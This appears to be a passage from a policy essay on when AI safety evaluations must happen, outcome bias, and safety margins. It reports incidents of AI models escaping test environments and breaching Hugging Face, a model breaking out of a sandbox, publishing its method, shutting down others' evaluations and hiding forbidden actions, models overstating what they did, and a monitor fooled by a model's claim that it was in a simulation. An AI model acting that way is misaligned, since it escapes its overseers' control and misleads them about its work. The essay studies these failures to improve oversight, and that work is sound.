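That is reassuring, but four rediscoveries are a small test of the search. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the effort as one that "almost no other developer could run". A smaller company with the same problem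 might have truthfully reported finding no incidents.

A developer can also find an incident and misjudge how serious it was. In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. After a longer analysis it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task, and that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It blamed the earlier judgement partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Anthropic also tested whether newer monitors would have caught the three incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour, but a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because it treated as true the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated.

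### How people judge decisions that turned out well

Psychologists have found that people often give a safe outcome too much weight, even when they know the numbers. The reasoning above assumes that they weigh it correctly.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which students judged other people's decisions after learning the results. In the first, 20 undergraduates read short cases. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated such decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). They gave higher ratings when the outcome was good than when it was bad, although the decision-maker had known the same facts in both versions. Students who told the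 researchers their view thought that outcomes should not affect the ratings, but outcomes still affected the ratings they gave.

Twenty students are a small sample, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment online with 692 people. They showed each person only good outcomes or only bad ones, and found a larger bias than in the original, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

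People can also mistake near misses for successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley described a project manager who, under time pressure before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft, skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version the mission went well. In another the flaw caused a fault, but the spacecraft's chance alignment with the sun saved the mission. In a third the alignment was unlucky and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the loss. Yet his lapse was the same in all three versions, and participants could see that only luck had saved the mission in the near miss.

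In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm. They told participants that a storm had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophic wheel failure. Half of the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75% of this group chose to drive, against 13% of those who knew nothing about past storms. Both groups could repeat the 40% figure correctly, but the people who knew of the earlier escapes were more comfortable with the risk.

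This reaction may be partly reasonable. If the risk is 40%, a rover survives three storms in a row only about 22% of the time, so a participant who heard of several safe crossings had some reason to suspect that the figure was too high. That would justify a lower estimate, but it less clearly justifies feeling calmer about the same estimate.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that whether a near miss leads people to take more risk depends on how it is described. They asked people to make choices about hurricanes threatening their homes, cruises in hurricane season, and deepwater oil drilling. People took more risk after reading about a past near miss described as a disaster that did not happen. If the description made plain how close the disaster had come, for instance by mentioning that a tree had crushed a neighbour's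 car, the effect disappeared or people became more cautious. A developer who states that "no harm followed" describes a near miss in the first way. A fuller account would include what could have happened and what prevented it.

Most participants in these studies made one imaginary choice, with nothing at stake, from a description that stated the odds. AI developers decide in groups, over months, and rarely know the odds. Dillon and Tinsley did include people from NASA and the space industry, so it is harder to attribute their spacecraft result to students' inexperience. But none of the experiments measured how often good luck misleads managers at AI companies, and it would be wrong to assume that every developer that points to a safe outcome has been misled.

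Outcomes carry information, so taking them into account is not always a bias. Baron and Hershey told their participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, but outsiders judging an AI developer know less than the developer did. If a release ends badly, they have reason to suspect that the developer overlooked something, even though the outcome came after the decision.

The reply is correct, but it supports blaming developers for bad outcomes much more than excusing them for good ones. In the earlier example, the critic puts the chance of a fault at 20% and the developer puts it at 2%. The chance of visible harm within six months is 4% under the critic's estimate and 0.4% under the developer's. If harm appears, a neutral judge who started at even odds becomes 91% confident in the critic's estimate. If no harm appears, the judge moves only one percentage point towards the developer's,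 because both estimates made that outcome very likely.

### The warnings before OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They show that staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in.

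In late May an internal team noticed that agents (models that work through tasks by themselves) were using an improvised message board and had reached the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI, they established that the evaluation was using the message board and had found a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

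Another alert followed on 5 July, after an internal software service failed. This time responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. Investigators later determined that this control began on 26 June, the day before staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI took the service offline and closed the weaknesses it knew of. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that the message board existed or what it meant. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

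The next day agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own evaluations, and on 20 July it found evidence that its models were involved. It said so publicly on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

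On 10 July, OpenAI could have defended its earlier decisions by saying that, as far as it knew, the activity staff first noticed in May had harmed nobody outside the company. It could still have said this in good faith on 18 July, although such harm had occurred by then.

Condemning the decision of 27 June because of what came after would also be outcome bias. In the responders' defence, a test of hacking ability is bound to set off security alarms, and staff who stopped every run that did so would get little testing done. But the responders had also linked the activity to an unapproved message board and to movement through the network, and pausing the run would only have delayed an OpenAI test. They had good reason to pause, and would have had the same reason if Hugging Face had never been harmed.

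The near-miss experiments suggest that a month of such activity without visible damage had made it look tolerable, which could explain the decision. A simpler explanation is that people did not pass on what they had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes both missed signals and a failure to act on them. OpenAI also had not run its existing monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

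OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its shorter account that they "should have". The second wording is stronger because it means that OpenAI ought to have acted on what it knew, not only that a better result was possible. Its new rule for the most severe alerts fits the stronger wording. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they no longer need to see damage before they stop a run.

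## Why an evaluation must come before the decision it informs

Responders who pause a run after a break-in can limit the damage but cannot undo it. Similarly, safety frameworks put evaluations before releases because a result can improve only decisions that people have not yet made. A short calculation shows how much less useful a test is when it comes late.

### What a test is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, explained how to calculate what information is worth to a decision-maker in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Claude Shannon's information theory, developed for communications, depends only on probabilities. Howard pointed out that if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either contains the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Someone making a decision also has to consider the consequences.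 Howard therefore calculated the value of information as the difference between the average result if a person sees it before choosing and the average result if they choose without it.

In a hypothetical release, a model will bring benefits worth 100, in any unit. It has a 1% chance of a serious fault, which would cause harm worth 5,000 to everyone affected, including the developer. A test costs 5, catches 80% of such faults and gives no false alarms. If it finds a fault, the developer cancels the release or withdraws the model. The test therefore finds a fault in 0.8% of cases and misses one in 0.2%.

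| When the developer tests | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 − (1% × 5,000) | 50 |
| Before release | (99.2% × 100) − (0.2% × 5,000) − 5 | 84.2 |
| After half the benefit and half the loss | First half: 50 − (1% × 2,500) = 25. Second half: (99.2% × 50) − (0.2% × 2,500) = 44.6. Test: −5 | 64.6 |
| After release, when nobody can recall the model | 100 − (1% × 5,000) − 5 | 45 |

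Testing first adds 34.2 to the average result. Testing halfway adds only 14.6, because the test can no longer affect the first half. In the last row, the test affects no decisions and subtracts 5 from the result, leaving the developer worse off than with no test.

Over 1,000 such releases, the developer would spend 5,000 on tests. In 992 of them, the test would raise no alarm and the developer would release the model as planned. In the other eight, the developer would avoid a loss of 5,000 and give up a benefit of 100 each time, saving 39,200 in total. So a developer that skips the test and later says "it would have changed nothing" will be right 99.2% of the time. Skipping was still a bad decision every time, because nobody could know beforehand which eight releases the test would stop.

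Skipping the test can be reasonable with other numbers. If everything else stays the same, the test is not worth running when the chance of a fault is below about 0.13%, or when a fault would cause a loss of less than 725. A small update to an old, weak model might well meet one of these conditions. Testing first would still be worth about 79 even if the test wrongly stopped 5% of sound models.

A developer may also benefit from skipping the test. Suppose it keeps the whole benefit of a release but bears only a tenth of the harm. Releasing untested is then worth 95 to the developer and testing first is worth 93.2, although the test's total value to everyone is unchanged. This is one reason for outsiders to want the developer to promise to test, rather than decide each time.

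### What a late test can still do

In the example, a late test is still worth running until about 87% of the benefit and loss has accrued, so a developer that has missed a test should normally run it at once.

Developers may object that testing first delays the model's benefits. Testing first is better than testing halfway only if the delay reduces the total benefit by less than 19.6, or about a fifth. For a model with a useful life of one year, that is roughly ten weeks. A test that takes a few days is well within that limit, but one that takes half a year exceeds it.

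A late test can prompt the developer to withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, or to add a safeguard. It can also inform the next release and help the developer correct a system card that customers still rely on. The figure of 45 leaves out these last two benefits, so a late test may be worth running even on a model the developer cannot withdraw. But it comes too late to protect people who have already used the model or to inform the executives' decision to release it.

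In July 2025, OpenAI was preparing to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone to run it. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that the company postponed the release indefinitely for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the chief executive's reason: "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". OpenAI published the weights of two models that August, after concluding that even a version deliberately retrained for misuse did not reach the company's High threshold. The extra tests may have changed nothing, but OpenAI could not have known that in July, and a bad result in September would have come too late to withhold the weights.

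A late test is also weaker because the people who read its results have already committed themselves, and the calculation leaves this out. Knox and Inkster studied a simple case of this in *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time* (1968). They asked people at a racetrack to rate their chosen horse's chances on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 3.48 among people about to place a two-dollar bet and 4.81 among people who had just placed one, although the second group had learned nothing new about the horses.

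Unlike gamblers, executives reading a safety evaluation have colleagues who can disagree with them, but they have also committed much more than two dollars. Once a company has announced a model and signed up customers, a worrying result means admitting a mistake in public, and many results are ambiguous enough to allow a more favorable reading. A developer that tests late can reduce this problem by writing down before testing which results would make it withdraw the model, and by asking someone who did not approve the release to interpret the results.

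### When only the report is late

A developer may also test on time but publish late, as Google said it had done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer then has the evidence when it needs it, but outsiders do not. A hospital choosing a model, or a government deciding whether to warn companies about a new hacking risk, decides on its own schedule. If the hospital signs a two-year contract in the first week and the report appears in the fourth, the report comes too late to inform the hospital's choice, just as a late test comes too late to inform a developer's.

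A late report is in one respect a smaller lapse than a late test, but outsiders often cannot tell which has occurred, as in Google's case. A developer could resolve this with little effort by giving its full results to an outside body before the release, so that body could confirm that the tests came first.

### Whether such tests ever stop a release

The worked example assumes that the developer will act on an alarm. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is good evidence that developers sometimes do. If AI companies always found a reason to release the model whatever the test results, a missing test would hardly matter.

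OpenAI had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did badly on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

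The regression matters because a developer that skips a test often points to the previous model's good results. Here the newer model was more capable but less trustworthy, so its predecessor's results would have misled OpenAI. Nobody will learn how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, and perhaps it would have done very little. But the tests changed the decision, at most a few weeks before the launch.

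Evaluations can also change a decision without stopping a release, so a count of cancelled launches would miss some of their effects. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that when OpenAI found in August that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Public cases show that tests sometimes change plans, but not how often, because developers do not have to announce every plan they drop.

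The sceptic has a better example in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic version that flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May OpenAI explained that its formal evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the update, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, so it went with the users' reaction, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

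The warning came in time here and the company overrode it, so doing a step on time is necessary but not sufficient. This was also a best case for late correction, because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and could replace it within days, which it could not have done with published weights. It still could not take back what the model had already told people. OpenAI later promised to let problems of this kind block a launch even when the numbers looked good. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, although the 2026 warning came from measured results, which are harder to dismiss than testers' impressions.

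### Claude Mythos Preview

Developers also need evidence before they deploy a model internally. By September 2026, OpenAI required models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. Anthropic had introduced a similar check in February for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Later events showed how much a test can miss even when it is done on time.

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as the evaluations run during training looked acceptable. This time it kept the model out of tools that act on its systems, such as its coding agent Claude Code, during a 24-hour review. A team ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, and tried to provoke it into stealing its own weights. They noticed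 that it sometimes claimed to have taken steps it hadn't, but they found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with internal use, which began on 24 February.

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations too, despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases, it did something it seemed to know was forbidden and tried to hide it.

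In the model's system card, Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" from such behaviour when it first deployed these versions internally. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's separate assessment of the risk that the model might act against the company's wishes, quotes this admission in slightly different wording. It attributes the behaviour mainly to training that generalised in unintended ways, which Anthropic would not expect to see directly in the training data. The admission covers only reckless actions of this kind. Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for its previous models, and considered the problems manageable.

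Anthropic therefore did the test before the decision, but the test failed to find the most worrying behaviour. The company says its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long work sessions, only a small group had access to the model, and the 24-hour limit led testers to concentrate on blatant failures. The behaviour was also hard to find because it was rare. Anthropic's monitoring later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, testers who read 1,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one attempt, while a million responses would contain about 100 on average.

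This supports a limited defence of learning by deployment, because some faults will show up only in wide use. Anthropic used what it learned to add training exercises that penalised the model for exceeding its permissions and for destructive shortcuts, and it found the final version much improved. It also plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more realistic tests. But the need to learn from wide use is a reason to widen access in stages and assess the evidence from each stage before starting the next. It does not excuse skipping the early test, which can still catch common faults before they do damage.

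Anthropic then gave outside organisations access to the model. On 7 April it published the *Alignment Risk Update* and announced Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic said in the announcement that many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks".

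This led to a dispute over whether Anthropic had broken its own policy. The version that took effect in February required Anthropic to publish a discussion of risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post from the time, argues that the partners' early access triggered this requirement. Its author sees no principled definition of public deployment that would include the 40 later organisations but exclude the launch partners, whose software runs much of the internet. However, the author doubts that the details matter much for catastrophic risk, except as a sign of whether Anthropic could follow harder rules.

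One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that the general public can use the model, and the public could not use this one. On that reading, Anthropic published its discussion before it had to. The author's best evidence against this reading is the system card, where Anthropic quotes the publication rule while explaining its decisions about the model, as though the rule applied. The commenter suggested that this passage might have been written when Anthropic still planned a general release. Another participant complained that Anthropic repeatedly implies a broad commitment and then retreats to a narrower reading when people hold it to the broad one.

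The system card does not settle the question, because Anthropic writes in one place that it decided to "release the model to a small number of partners" and in a footnote that the model "has not been released". Since the policy did not define public deployment, it is hard to call this a clear lapse. The rule's purpose still supports the critic's view, because outsiders need to know how a new model changes the risk once it is working on systems the developer does not control, whether or not ordinary customers can buy it.

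The policy also required Anthropic to publish the same kind of discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. By 7 April staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks, but the 30 days ran from the determination, not from the start of use, and the policy set no deadline for making one. The post's author considers this part unclear because Anthropic never stated whether a risk that was "very low, but higher than for previous models" counted as significantly higher.

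The missing date is a worse problem than the possible breach. A developer cannot determine that its model's risk is significant until it understands that risk, so the less it understands, the later its deadline falls. Anthropic's admission about February shows that this can happen. The author recommends requiring the determination before internal use, which would remove the problem.

Anthropic could argue that no harm was done in the weeks before 7 April, since the outside pilot users reported no serious incidents related to alignment. Some of those users had the earlier versions that caused the worst incidents inside Anthropic. In the system card, Anthropic urges partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. That advice was most useful to partners on the day they first connected the model to their systems. Anthropic may have given it to them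 privately then, in which case only the public got it late.

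## How late and weak evaluations use up safety margins

A developer that tested late may argue that its framework left room for a short delay. If the previous test put a model far below the dangerous level, three more days could hardly have made it dangerous. This argument relies on a safety margin. It can be good if the developer knows how wide the margin was and how much of it other mistakes had already used.

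### What engineers keep in reserve

Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) distinguishes between safety factors and safety margins, two ways that engineers keep strength or space in reserve. A safety factor is a multiple, so a bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load that engineers expect to cross it. A safety margin in the strict sense is an added amount, such as the minimum distance that planes keep from each other in flight. AI policy uses the terms more loosely, and the "6x safety buffer" that Anthropic adopted in 2023 is a safety factor.

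Structural engineers want these reserves to cover five sources of failure: unexpectedly heavy loads, unexpectedly weak materials, errors in their theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. They can treat loads and materials statistically, though they rarely have enough data about the extremes. The other three sources are mistakes or gaps in the engineers' own work. Engineers add a reserve on top of their calculations because, in Hansson's view, a calculation is unlikely to correct accurately for the possibility that it is wrong.

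For an AI developer, the main equivalents are measurement error, growth in the model between tests, and unknown hazards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a European code that some developers have promised to follow, requires a safety margin for similar factors when developers judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people might get around or switch off. Developers must also describe their margins to the EU's AI Office before they put the model on the market. The code sets no minimum size, so a developer could choose a thin margin but would have to justify it.

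A margin is different from a safeguard such as a misuse filter. A rule to install the filter well before the model becomes dangerous creates a margin for error in the developer's estimate of when that will happen. Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 principles from the engineering literature in *Principles of engineering safety*, and likewise put safety reserves and procedural safeguards in separate categories.

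A margin is also more definite than caution because it has a size and a starting point, so someone can check how much of it is left. A developer that promises to "take extra care" may well be safer for it, but nobody can measure how much of that care a three-day delay has used up.

Each margin covers a particular danger. Engineers may choose one safety factor against permanent bending and another against metal fatigue. Similarly, a model's distance from the threshold for biological weapons does not excuse a late test of its hacking ability.

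### How Anthropic built a 6x buffer

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to pause training if a model was about to need protections that were not ready. But models improve during training and good tests take time, so a model could pass a threshold before the company noticed. Anthropic therefore designed its tests "to trigger at slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about". It also promised to test "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It "aimed to set the size of our safety buffer to 6x", though the tests still had to achieve this.

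Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a poor guide to ability over time because researchers keep finding methods that get more out of the same amount. Effective compute corrects for this by counting better methods as if they were extra compute. If a developer doubles its compute and also finds a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold, though this does not make the model four times as dangerous. In its second policy, from October 2024, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from training the baseline model with K times the compute. It called the concept "fairly new" and its measurement an open research question.

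If a model falls just short of setting off the alarm, the developer may keep training it until effective compute has grown fourfold, when the next test is due. Danger begins at sixfold growth, so the remaining margin is a factor of only 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). Anthropic meant this margin to let training continue safely during the next evaluation.

How long the safety margin lasts depends on the speed of training. If a run uses computing power at a constant rate and the model narrowly passes a test on day 10, the next test is due on day 40 and danger begins on day 60. The testers have 20 days between the two, so starting three days late is tolerable. If a much faster run narrowly passes on day 1, the next test is due on day 4 and danger begins on day 6. A three-day delay would then take the model past the danger point before the test started.

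### What replaced it

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in its second policy. It kept the fourfold trigger and extended the three-month interval to six months. Its testers now had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available methods for improving it after training progressed surprisingly fast. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round of tests. If they could not make this case, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic later explained in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the exact buffer it needed.

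The second policy was also less strict about lateness. Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed, and a full assessment "should ideally be concluded within about a month" after that. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the change, a critic asked for a firm promise to do a full assessment at least every six months. Someone writing on Anthropic's behalf replied that the policy already meant this. But an assessment that finished three weeks after the six months would still have met the policy's ideal, whereas a three-day delay had counted as a lapse under the old rule.

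Anthropic removed the numerical triggers when it rewrote the policy in 2026 and now relies on periodic risk reports, with separate analyses of significantly more capable models. A report may describe Anthropic's models as they were 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later. Without a separate analysis, the public assessment could be about seven months old by then.

Anthropic had a good reason to give up the 6x figure, because an honest forecast is better than a precise number that nobody can support. But outsiders could at least check a delay against a stated buffer, which they cannot easily do with an informal forecast.

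### Three days against a factor of six

The late tests in 2024 missed the three-month deadline by three days, or about 3% of the interval. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, three days add about 1% (4^(3/365) ≈ 1.011), which is trivial compared with a sixfold buffer.

Faster growth changes this only a little. In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic gives an example in which compute and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress then doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. These figures illustrate a definition and are not forecasts, but they are useful for testing the buffer.

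| Growth in effective compute per year | Added by a three-day delay | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time to use up a 6x buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.1% | 1.4x | 2x | 15.5 months |
| 9x | 1.8% | 1.7x | 3x | 9.8 months |
| 81x | 3.7% | 3x | 9x | 4.9 months |

The length of the interval matters more than the three days, which are unimportant in every row. At the fastest rate, even a developer that tested exactly every six months would overshoot the buffer, unless a compute-based rule made it test sooner.

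The 1% is also less certain than it looks. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools after the main training. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the size of these gains, but a new tool might add nothing for two months and then a great deal in one weekend.

### How lapses combine

Suppose that testers leave out some elicitation techniques, so the test understates the model's effective compute by a factor of 3. The model appears to be just below the alarm threshold but is really at about three times that level. The developer therefore keeps training until the next test is due, and effective compute grows by another factor of 4 in the meantime. Both factors are invented for illustration.

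The sixfold buffer would have covered either the test's threefold underestimate or the fourfold growth since then, but not both. Together they put the model at 12 times its measured level, which is twice the level where danger begins. The next test might not reveal this, because a test with the same weakness would show only a fourfold increase.

A developer could defend the weak test by saying that its error was well within the margin, and could say the same of the growth. Both statements would be correct, but the conclusion that the model was safe would be false, because it would count the same margin twice. In its 2024 review, Anthropic gave separate reasons why the late tests, the weak elicitation and the unestablished buffer posed little risk, but did not estimate their combined effect.

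Weak elicitation makes it harder to know how capable the model is, and without an established buffer, nobody knows how much error is tolerable. Together, these problems are more worrying than the three-day delay, which adds almost nothing to either.

Lapses can also offset each other, which is the best argument for Anthropic's longer interval. Suppose rushed quarterly tests hide a factor of 3 and careful six-monthly tests hide only a factor of 2. At fourfold yearly growth, the quarterly schedule uses up to 4.2 of the sixfold buffer (3 × 1.41) and the six-monthly one up to 4 (2 × 2), so the slower schedule is slightly safer. At ninefold growth, the quarterly schedule uses up to 5.2 and the six-monthly one up to 6, the whole buffer. A developer that extends its deadlines to get better tests therefore needs to show that the tests improve by more than the model grows in the extra time.

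### Margins nobody has measured

To rely on a safety margin, a developer needs some estimate of where danger begins, how capable the model is now and how fast it is improving. If one of these estimates is missing, the margin may still be wide, but the developer cannot cite it to explain why a lapse was harmless.

Even the position of the danger line can be unclear. Anthropic's first policy placed a model at the next safety level if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, "as defined by" a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. The critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the Claude 3 Opus evaluation report had wrongly treated this threshold as a "yellow line", or early warning. The reply was that the two sides were only using different terms.

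If 50% was the danger line, an alarm at 50% left no buffer, but if it was only the alarm, the danger should have been a sixfold increase in effective compute away. The words "as defined by" support the critic's reading. In Anthropic's favour, the tasks tested for early signs in a laboratory, with nobody trying to stop the model, so a model that passed them might still have been far from surviving in the real world.

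### Whether a developer may spend its margin

Developers can fairly reply that margins exist to be used, since a bridge needs its extra strength only when it carries more than the expected load. The first policy gives this reply some support. If Anthropic discovered that its testers had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that, because of the buffer, it usually wouldn't need to withdraw the model.

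That was a plan for dealing with an error after discovering it, and a deliberate delay is different. Suppose a bridge has a 10-tonne limit and a safety factor of 2, so it should hold 20 tonnes. A haulier who knows this drives a 15-tonne lorry across every day, and nothing happens. Then hidden rust weakens the bridge by 30%, to 14 tonnes. A 10-tonne lorry would still cross safely, but the 15-tonne lorry brings the bridge down. To save time, the haulier had been using strength that the engineers had reserved for problems like rust.

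Engineers count human error among the things a safety margin should cover, so a developer that misread the calendar and tested three days late can say that the margin served its purpose. Its next good test will also restore the margin by measuring the model again. A developer that planned the delay has a weaker case, because it could have planned to start earlier.

A developer may also believe, perhaps rightly, that its margin is too wide. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test set off an alarm and the company concluded that the test was too conservative, with a buffer larger than 6x, it had to write new tests and amend the policy before training continued. This order matters because a developer that narrows its margin openly and in advance has to defend the new width. If it waits until it has missed a deadline, it has an obvious motive to find the old margin excessive.

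The most serious objection to wide safety margins is that they are expensive. Hansson considers a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. An analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and leaving them out could then be disastrous. But this argument sets no limit on how many lifeboats to include, since the calculation behind any number could also be wrong.

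Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, regard probability estimates and safety factors as complementary, with the estimates most useful for setting priorities and judging how well safety measures work. An AI developer could use its estimates to decide which tests need the widest margins. But if it justifies using up a margin by citing a low risk estimate, it removes the protection it would need if that estimate were wrong.

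### How well developers can measure the distance now

Testers can greatly underestimate a model's abilities by leaving out something simple, such as repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts, it will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. An attacker who can recognise a success needs only one, so a test with a single attempt would badly underrate the danger. Safety training can also hide ability, because a model may refuse a task it could do. For this reason, Anthropic promised in 2024 to test versions without such training and to consider what a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning, tools and expert prompting.

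Google's upgraded Deep Think suggests how large the effect can be. If it was Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoning for longer, as Zvi Mowshowitz concluded, the extra reasoning removed about a third of the model's errors on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on that test can't be converted into a multiple of effective compute, but a developer that tested only the standard mode would have underestimated the capabilities available to its customers.

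Developers have also become less sure whether their models have crossed thresholds. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic rated the danger from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It also said that its methods for assessing research ability were becoming saturated. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart or measure how much margin is left.

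Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI had a similar difficulty in August 2026, when it needed more than three weeks to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold.

This uncertainty is a bigger problem if the errors tend to go in one direction, and there is reason to expect that they do. GovAI reports that when Anthropic rewrote its policy, it said it had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing one could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Errors in the same direction add up, so a margin wide enough for random mistakes may be too thin for biased ones.

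A developer that is unsure of its safety margin can take the next precaution early. Anthropic's policy in February 2026 required a detailed analysis of the risks from misaligned models only after a model crossed the research threshold. But when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that the model was below the threshold.

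## Blame and penalties when no harm followed

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, skip the same safety test because their executives want to keep to a launch date. Their models share a hidden fault. A criminal finds it in Alder's model and uses it to shut down hospitals across a country, and patients die. A routine update happens to remove the fault from Birch's model before anyone finds it. Both companies made the same choice with the same information, so it is hard to name anything that Alder did worse. Yet most people would blame Alder more, and Alder would face lawsuits that Birch would not.

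### Moral luck

Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck*, first published in 1976, is the best-known statement of this problem. Nagel starts from the common belief that people deserve blame only for what they can control. He describes a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has only a small oversight to regret. The driver does not control whether a child runs into the road, yet how much blame he deserves seems to depend on it.

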